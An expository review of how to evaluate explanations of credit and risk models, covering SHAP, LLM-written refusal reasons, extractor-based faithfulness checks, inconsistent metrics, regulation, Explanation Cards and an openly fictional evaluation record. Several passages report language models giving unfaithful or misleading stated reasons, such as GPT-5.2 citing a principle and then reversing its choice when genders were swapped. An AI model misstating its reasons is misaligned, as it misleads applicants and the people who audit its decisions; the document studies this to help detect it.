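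Automated measures of plausibility don't reliably detect false explanations. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested perplexity, which measures how improbable a piece of text is according to a language model. Perplexity usually rose when they rewrote individual reasons to sound absurd. But when they reversed the SHAP table, the models generated plausible reasons for the false claims, so perplexity didn't rise consistently, and it fell for two of the four models.

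### Checking the language model that does the checking

A lender could use another language model to grade each explanation for faithfulness, but that model may accept the same falsehoods that the first one generated. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, also warn that such judgements are inconsistent and depend heavily on the wording of the prompt.

Extraction is safer because the language model only reports what the text contains, without seeing the correct answers, and a program does the comparison. Extractors still make mistakes. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct. They chose an extractor from a different company than the models that wrote the text, because language models tend to favour text written by models from their own family.

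Planting known errors is a good way to test the checker. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues shuffled the attributions behind 60 texts, and a check using their extractor flagged all 60. It also wrongly flagged one of 53 correct texts written by people. The shuffled texts were easy to catch, though, because most contained several errors. A harder test would reverse a single sign and include true statements that sound wrong, such as a missing checking account counting in the applicant's favour.

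Checking can also improve the text. He and Martens sent each list of errors back to the language model that wrote the text for correction, and with Claude Sonnet 4.5 the number of unfaithful texts fell from 30 in 100 to 3 in 100. But the same model wrote the corrections and extracted the claims for the final count, so a lender should confirm such a result by using a different checker or having people read a sample. He and Martens also tried a majority vote among five extractors, which improved the results for four of the five language models. Voting removes occasional errors, but not those caused by a bias that all five extractors share. When He and Martens added feedback on how well the text flowed, the order of the factors became less accurate on four of the five datasets.

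### When a language model makes the decision

If a language model makes the decision itself, researchers may have to compute SHAP values before they can compare its reasons with them. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) computed them for four small open models on three financial datasets, including LendingClub loans. They asked each model whether an input would have a positive, negative or neutral effect, then compared the answer with whether the input's SHAP values rose or fell as the input increased. When the prompt also asked for a brief reason, the models' answers matched SHAP for 8, 7, 7 and 3 of the loan data's twelve numerical inputs. Random answers would match for about four.

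Twelve inputs are too few for precise conclusions, since even the best result is compatible with a true rate from 35% to 90%. The SHAP values were also rough estimates from only four orderings of the inputs. More seriously, the question was about the prediction task in general, not about a particular applicant or how the model made its own predictions. A loan officer asked whether income affects repayment would similarly talk about borrowers rather than explain how they decide on loans.

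*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) found that language models' explanations often disagreed with SHAP on LendingClub loans. The language models also ranked inputs differently from a boosted model, but that isn't evidence that their explanations were bad, because they may have relied on different inputs than the boosted model did.

A better test is whether a model's stated reasons help predict what it does when the case changes. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which isn't specific to finance, found that they generally do. But about 7% of explanations from leading models, and 15% from small ones, misled every model that used them to make a prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose not to intervene, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the victims' genders, it intervened. A lender could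 run a similar test by changing only an applicant's sex.

Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt, and asking for an explanation may change the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) therefore argues against treating a single run as conclusive. The evaluator should use the same prompt throughout and compare rates over many calls. Suppose a model refuses our applicant in 18 of 20 calls and always cites the delinquency. After the evaluator clears the delinquency, the model still refuses in 17 of 20. Either the delinquency has little to do with the decision, or the other problems are enough for a refusal on their own. Resetting everything except the delinquency would help to distinguish these two explanations. With only one call before the change and one after, the evaluator would have had about a 14% chance of seeing a refusal turn into an approval, and could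 have concluded that the delinquency was decisive.

### A model trained to explain mortgage decisions

In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (January 2026), Cheng, Wang and Ghose tried to tie the explanation to the decision through training. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on US mortgage applications from 2024. The model writes private reasoning, then an explanation, and then its decision. One stage of training rewarded the model for matching the lender's decision, and a later stage rewarded messages to consumers for using polite phrases and being readable at an eighth-grade level or below, but neither stage rewarded faithfulness.

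The training raised accuracy from 62.7% to 84.5% with the prompt for experts. A boosted model reached 87.5%, and approving everyone would score about 75%. Cheng and colleagues didn't test faithfulness directly. They argue that because the explanation comes before the decision, rewarding correct decisions favours explanations that contain the factors behind those decisions. They also reviewed examples and judged that the trained model used more evidence from each case.

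This argument is incomplete because the private reasoning comes even earlier. The model could decide on a refusal in that reasoning, then write an explanation that leaves out the real reason. A direct test is to edit the explanation, for instance by replacing a low income with an irrelevant detail, and check whether the decision changes.

The training for tone also affected the model's decisions, which the paper plays down. Accuracy with the consumer prompt fell only from 84.0% to 82.5%, but the reported precision and recall imply that the share of lender-refused applications that the model also refused fell from about 70% to 40%. The friendlier explanations may have led to more approvals, or the training may have changed the decisions directly.

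Three loan professionals compared 30 pairs of explanations from the original and trained models and preferred the trained model's in 24. They rated its explanations higher for focusing on relevant risks, fitting the decision to the case and conveying the reasons. In an online study with 110 participants, the trained model's messages won 418 of 536 comparisons and scored higher on clarity, politeness, fairness, actionability, reasonableness, trustworthiness and satisfaction. These ratings don't measure faithfulness, because the raters saw only the application and the messages, not how the model behaved when an input changed. The trained model also made better decisions, which probably made its explanations seem better.

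### Which parts of a company report drive a risk score?

US public companies must describe their main risks in their annual reports. In *Shapley in Context*, published in July 2026, Chen and Guo (2026) had GPT-5.2 score these disclosures from 0 (no risk) to 10 (extreme risk) and used Shapley values to divide the score among the sections. They repeated the process 30 times and averaged the results. To measure stability across the runs, they used the average change in each section's rank:

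Coᵢ = average over runs of | Rᵢ − Rᵢ* |

Rᵢ is the section's rank in one run, and Rᵢ* is its rank by average attribution. Zero means the rank never changed. The table shows the results for Silicon Valley Bank's 2022 report, its last before the bank collapsed in March 2023. The total score was 10.0.

| Section | Average attribution | Average rank change |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | 4.04 | 0 |
| Market and liquidity | 2.75 | 0 |
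| Operational | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Legal, compliance and regulatory | 1.01 | 0.67 |
| Strategic, reputational and other | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| General | 0.22 | 0 |

The top two sections and the last one kept the same rank in every run. If the other three had appeared in random order each time, their rank changes would average 1, 0.67 and 1, almost exactly what Chen and Guo found. An analyst should therefore treat those three as tied. The attributed amounts also vary between runs. The 95% interval for the average credit attribution is narrow, at 3.92 to 4.15, but it implies that a single run typically differs from the average by about 0.3.

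Wells Fargo's 2024 report also scored 10.0, but its sections contributed more evenly. The section on the economy, markets and liquidity contributed 2.32, credit 2.16 and regulation 2.11, with average rank changes of 0.50 to 0.77.

To check faithfulness, Chen and Guo removed the k most important sections and measured the average change in the score, then did the same with the k least important. Removing the most important sections changed the score much more. This is reassuring, but even a rough ranking would usually pass this test. It would be more informative to compare the Shapley ranking with other rankings, such as one based on section length.

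The prompt for the two banks is a bigger problem. It contained the full disclosure and a request to score every combination of sections in a single reply, so the sections that were supposed to be missing were still in GPT-5.2's input. It also included instructions to use the full 0–10 scale and to give generic statements a zero, which may explain why both banks scored 10.0 and why the "General" section scored so low. GPT-5.2's training data may also have covered Silicon Valley Bank's collapse. Chen and Guo note that the attributions fit the bank's history, but this doesn't show that they are faithful to how the model scored the text.

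Their third example, the shoe company Crocs, is better evidence because they scored each combination in a separate call. GPT-5.2 compared the 2021 and 2020 disclosures and rated the increase in risk at 5.33 on a scale from −10 to 10. The financial section contributed 2.80 and the company strategy section 1.84, after Crocs took on debt to buy another shoe brand. The economy section contributed −0.70 as the pandemic eased. The financial section ranked first in every run, while the rank of the international operations section, which contributed only 0.24, moved by 0.67 places on average.

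## Why published evaluations are hard to compare

Chen and Guo report stability as an average change in rank, Uddin and Aziz as Kendall's W, and Visani and colleagues as the share of inputs that two runs have in common. Nobody can convert these figures into one another, so a lender can't use them to determine which explainer is the most stable. Many papers report no stability figure.

### How researchers evaluate explanations

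In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta and colleagues (2022) searched twelve major computer-science conferences for work published from 2014 to 2020. They found 312 papers that introduced a way to explain a model.

| Type of evaluation | Share of the 312 papers |
|---|---|
| Only anecdotal evidence, such as a few convincing examples | 33% |
| Quantitative evaluation | 58% |
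| User study | 22% |
| User study with domain experts | about 5% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a paper can appear in several rows. The original gives the last figure as 23% of the papers with user studies, or about 16 papers, which is easy to mistake for 23% of all papers. The 22% for user studies is higher than the one in seven that Rawal and colleagues give, apparently for the same set of papers.

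Quantitative evaluation became slightly more common over the period, while user studies stayed at around 20%. But quantitative tests don't necessarily measure faithfulness. About 40% of the papers with quantitative evaluation measured only one property, often plausibility, which Nauta and colleagues call coherence and define as agreement with what people already know or believe.

Researchers can choose from many properties when they evaluate explanations. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, summarises a 2025 seminar at which Timo Speith of the University of Bayreuth presented preliminary results from a review of 160 publications. He had found nearly 250 proposed properties. Some are synonyms and others overlap, and readers have to work out for themselves which ones are the same.

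Reviews of the finance literature suggest that tests of explanations are uncommon, though none gives a full count. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in finance* (Černevičienė and Kabašinskas, 2024) reviews 138 articles from 2005 to 2022 and reports that only 16 evaluated new explanation techniques or frameworks. This figure leaves out papers that applied an existing explainer, so it doesn't show how many of the 138 tested their explanations.

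They also conclude that most researchers prioritize evaluating the prediction model over evaluating the explainer. The evaluations they describe have little in common. A study of card fraud measured how closely the explainer's simple model reproduced the fraud model's scores. Another study compared the accuracy of two explainers. A third reported a neural network's prediction error, which doesn't test explanations.

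Yeo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from 68 papers. The vast majority evaluated only how well the model predicted and treated this as a proxy for explanation quality. This is a poor proxy because a model can predict defaults very well while its explainer gives everyone the same four reasons. Yeo and colleagues' 2023 preprint covers 69 papers and marks 11 in its tables as having evaluated explanations. The text mentions at least three more, which would make about one in five. The methods in these papers ranged from expert judgement to statistical measures of faithfulness and stability.

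Nobody seems to know what share of financial papers test the faithfulness, stability or usefulness of explanations, and more recent reviews don't report it. *Performance, Fairness, and Explainability in AI-Based Credit Scoring* (2026) covers 43 studies and counts the ten that tested or proposed ways to reduce bias, but not those that tested explanations. *Opening the Black Box of Financial AI*, a summary of a 2026 analysis of 90 articles, sorts them by topic. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (2025) sorts studies by model, data, explanation method and application.

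### One word for several quantities

A sufficiency score of 0.9 is very poor under DeYoung and colleagues' definition, where lower is better, but good under Dasgupta and colleagues' definition, which *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also uses.

"Stability" is just as ambiguous. *A Benchmark Study on the Stability of Interpretability in Credit Scoring* (2025) uses three measures of it, including the coefficient of variation. A score of 0.9 is close to perfect on Văduva and colleagues' index, but a coefficient of variation of 0.9 means the attributions are very unstable.

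Definitions also differ in whether they take the model's behaviour into account. Nauta and colleagues define "continuity" as requiring similar explanations for similar inputs only where the model responds to them in nearly the same way. The jump in Shapley values between 71% and 69% utilisation would therefore count against SHAP on a plain distance measure but not on a continuity test, because the model's score jumped too.

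Metrics with different names can disagree for good reasons, as the comparisons of faithfulness tests showed. Different metrics that share a name cause more trouble, because readers can't tell from the name that they differ.

### The same formula with different settings and data

Two papers can use the same formula and still get results that aren't comparable. For the applicant with four adverse factors, changing the reference profile cut the comprehensiveness of one pair of reasons from 7 to 3. Nobody can reproduce a paper's result unless it reports its reference profile, the number of inputs it changed and the output it measured. Some papers also label their inputs with codes or abbreviations and give no legend, which Černevičienė and Kabašinskas complain about. Readers then can't judge whether those inputs would make sense as reasons for a refusal.

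Studies that name the same dataset can use different versions of it. *Performance, Fairness, and Explainability in AI-Based Credit Scoring* cut the LendingClub data from over a million loans with 145 features to 25,535 loans with 25. Two random lists of four inputs would share 3% of their inputs on average in the full version and 16% in the reduced one, so the same level of agreement between explainers is less impressive on the reduced data. German Credit also varied, with 20 inputs in Văduva and colleagues' experiments and 16 in Hwang and colleagues'.

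German Credit is also very small, with 1,000 applicants, 30% of them bad risks. A typical test set of 200 therefore contains about 60 bad risks. If an explainer passes some test on 80% of those 60, the 95% interval runs from about 68% to 88%. Papers that test on different 200-person samples can easily rank two explainers in opposite orders by chance. The loan amounts are in Deutschmarks, a currency Germany gave up in 2002, so success on this dataset is weak evidence that an explainer will work on a modern lender's model.

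Lenders have better data but seldom release them. *Performance, Fairness, and Explainability in AI-Based Credit Scoring* notes that privacy rules limit the supply of public financial datasets, particularly in Brazil. Without the records and the model, an outsider can't rerun a lender's test with a different reference profile or a stricter baseline. Synthetic data, such as the account-opening records that Jesus and colleagues released, avoid the privacy problem, but explainers may behave differently on real records.

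### Different readers and few experts

Studies also test explanations for different readers, who need different things from them. In a study that Yeo and colleagues cite, supervisors considered every type of information about a model relevant, but banks considered only some types relevant. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that technical details alone don't give a credit applicant knowledge they can act on. A good score on a test designed for model validators therefore doesn't show that an explanation is suitable for a refusal letter.

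Professional users are hard to recruit, so studies test only a handful, as the fraud experiments did, use lay participants or involve no participants at all. Studies also use different control groups. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) say in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that most user studies in the field compare a new explanation with no explanation. They argue that this proves little, because most explanations raise satisfaction whether or not they are correct. A study that compares SHAP with no explanation can therefore report a large benefit while one that compares it with a placebo explanation reports none, even if SHAP works equally well in both. Replications could resolve some of these conflicts, but Stumpf and colleagues note in their seminar summary that few exist.

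Legal rules haven't forced researchers to agree on a test. US lenders must give accurate reasons, but the rules don't specify a metric. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) adds that SHAP or LIME output doesn't establish legal sufficiency without further validation and compliance controls. According to *Performance, Fairness, and Explainability in AI-Based Credit Scoring*, South African credit regulators require interpretations that people can understand. A lender could meet that requirement with a clear but incorrect explanation.

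### Should everyone use the same test?

*Unifying VXAI*, a systematic review of evaluation methods, says that the field lacks standardised protocols and agreement on metrics. One response is to call for formal definitions and shared benchmarks. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues (2026) argue that popular explainers don't address well-defined problems and, as a result, assign importance to inputs that are statistically unrelated to the outcome. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to define formally what an explanation should achieve, then design methods and tests to match.

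Shanklin and colleagues take the opposing view that the right test depends on what the explanation is for. Suppose, for example, that a lender's model judges an applicant's balance relative to the regional average. The regional average might be unrelated to default on its own, so an explanation that credits it would look mistaken to someone studying what causes default. But the model did use it, and a US refusal notice may have to name it. A benchmark that penalised every such attribution would reward inaccurate notices.

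These positions are more compatible than they sound. Haufe and colleagues expect formal definitions to differ between uses, and people who say the test depends on the use still need a precise definition once they have chosen a use. Stumpf and colleagues want more standardised practice but also tell developers to fit their evaluation to the task. The sensible compromise is to standardise what papers report and let the use determine the test. A shared test would be valuable within a single use. For example, thousands of US lenders write refusal notices under the same rules, so they could reasonably adopt the same baselines and the same number of reasons. A single ranking of explainers across notices, fraud reviews and model validation would be less useful, because the top explainer would depend mostly on which test the organisers picked.

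### What standards bodies and supervisors have issued

The official documents mostly offer guidance. ISO/IEC TS 6254, a voluntary technical specification from 2025, describes objectives for explainability and methods that can help meet them. It covers stakeholders from policymakers to end users, but doesn't set a passing score or a faithfulness test that lenders must use.

*Managing explanations*, published in 2025 by the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, discusses how supervisors could adapt their guidance on model risk to AI. It suggests that they could accept models that are harder to explain but perform better, as long as banks add adequate safeguards. As a discussion paper, it doesn't bind banks, and it prescribes no test of explanations.

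National supervisors have left similar gaps. The US guidance of April 2026 mentions interpretability measures, and Singapore's monetary authority asks firms to follow principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. *Performance, Fairness, and Explainability in AI-Based Credit Scoring* concludes that supervisory frameworks don't explicitly state how lenders must implement explainability. A bank can therefore choose a suitable test, but it can also choose one that its explainer is sure to pass. A supervisor could prevent this without prescribing a metric by asking the bank to justify its choice before seeing the results.

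### Explanation Cards

Günther and colleagues propose the Explanation Card, a reporting format for people who receive explanations. Each card accompanies an explanation, with a plain-language description of what the reader can and can't conclude from it. The company that provides the explanation has to work this out, instead of relying on the reader to know the method's limits.

Their loan example uses a decision tree trained on South German Credit, a version of the German Credit data. The model refuses an applicant who has no savings, and a counterfactual explanation suggests saving 100 Deutschmarks. The card adds that:

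- the advice still holds if the applicant saves more than that
- it holds only as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account
- housing and other credits don't affect the prediction
- a change of job or in the number of dependants could lead to another refusal
- similar applicants under 26.5 years old, with no checking account and less than 100 Deutschmarks saved, get the same advice.

Mathematical guarantees support these statements. For example, the counterfactual x_C is stable if it lies between limits l and u, and the model's score f(x) is at least the approval threshold t for every record x between those limits. The applicant can then change any input within the limits and still get the loan.

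The warning about the checking account shows why a card is useful. Without the warning, an applicant might open a checking and a savings account on the same day and be refused again. A validator who read the card would also want to know why the model treats a checking account as a disadvantage.

A card can be short for a small decision tree, which has simple boundaries, but a boosted model with hundreds of inputs might allow only narrow guarantees or need a card too long to read. Lenders should test the cards on borrowers, for instance by asking whether they can open a checking account before reapplying. A card helps an applicant judge how far to rely on one explanation, but a validator or researcher also needs to know how the lender tested the explainer across many applicants.

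### A one-page evaluation record

The record below is for that second purpose. It describes a fictional lender that uses an explainer to choose reasons for refusal notices, and every figure is invented. It gives the faithfulness results next to two baselines: four random groups of inputs, and one fixed list for everybody. A score alone would mean little to another lender.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
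| Purpose | Select up to four principal reasons for US refusal notices. Not for fraud reviews or advice on reapplying. |
| Model | Boosted trees, version 3.2, with 48 inputs in 12 groups. Training data: 210,000 loans, including 9,400 defaults. |
| Output explained | Log-odds of default. The lender refuses applicants above a 10% predicted risk. |
| Explainer | Exact Shapley values for the 12 groups. |
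| Reference profile | 1,000 approved applicants with a predicted risk of 8–10%. The explainer and the tests use the same records. |
| Selection rule | The four groups with the largest positive values. A fixed order settles ties within 0.05. |
| Test sample | 2,000 random refused applicants from January to June 2026, none in the training data. |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Resetting the four named groups lowers the log-odds by 1.1 on average. Random groups: 0.4. Fixed list: 0.7. |
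| Sufficiency (lower is better) | Resetting all the other groups lowers the log-odds by 0.2 on average. Random groups: 0.8. Fixed list: 0.5. |
| Check on real records | The model approves 6% of applicants who are similar on the named groups. Random groups: 35%. |
| Reruns and reference sample | Reruns give identical reasons. A new sample of 1,000 reference applicants changes the list for 6% of applicants (95% interval: 5–7%). |
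| Small changes | Income changed by 3% and counts by one, with ratios recalculated. 8% of altered applications get a different decision. Of the rest, 85% keep the same four reasons. |
| Retraining | Across 25 models with different seeds, applicants keep 3.3 of their four reasons on average. |
| Weakest results | For 240 applicants with credit files under a year old, comprehensiveness is only 0.6. |
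| Test with people | Of 600 lay participants, 88% correctly identified the stated reasons, but 31% wrongly thought that fixing the first one would guarantee approval (95% interval: 27–35%). No test yet with refused customers. |
| Decision | Approved for notices, with an added sentence saying that fixing one reason may not be enough. Staff check the reasons for credit files under a year old. |
| Retest when | The model, reference profile, selection rule or wording changes. |
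| Available to outsiders | Test code, all settings and synthetic records. The loan records are confidential. |
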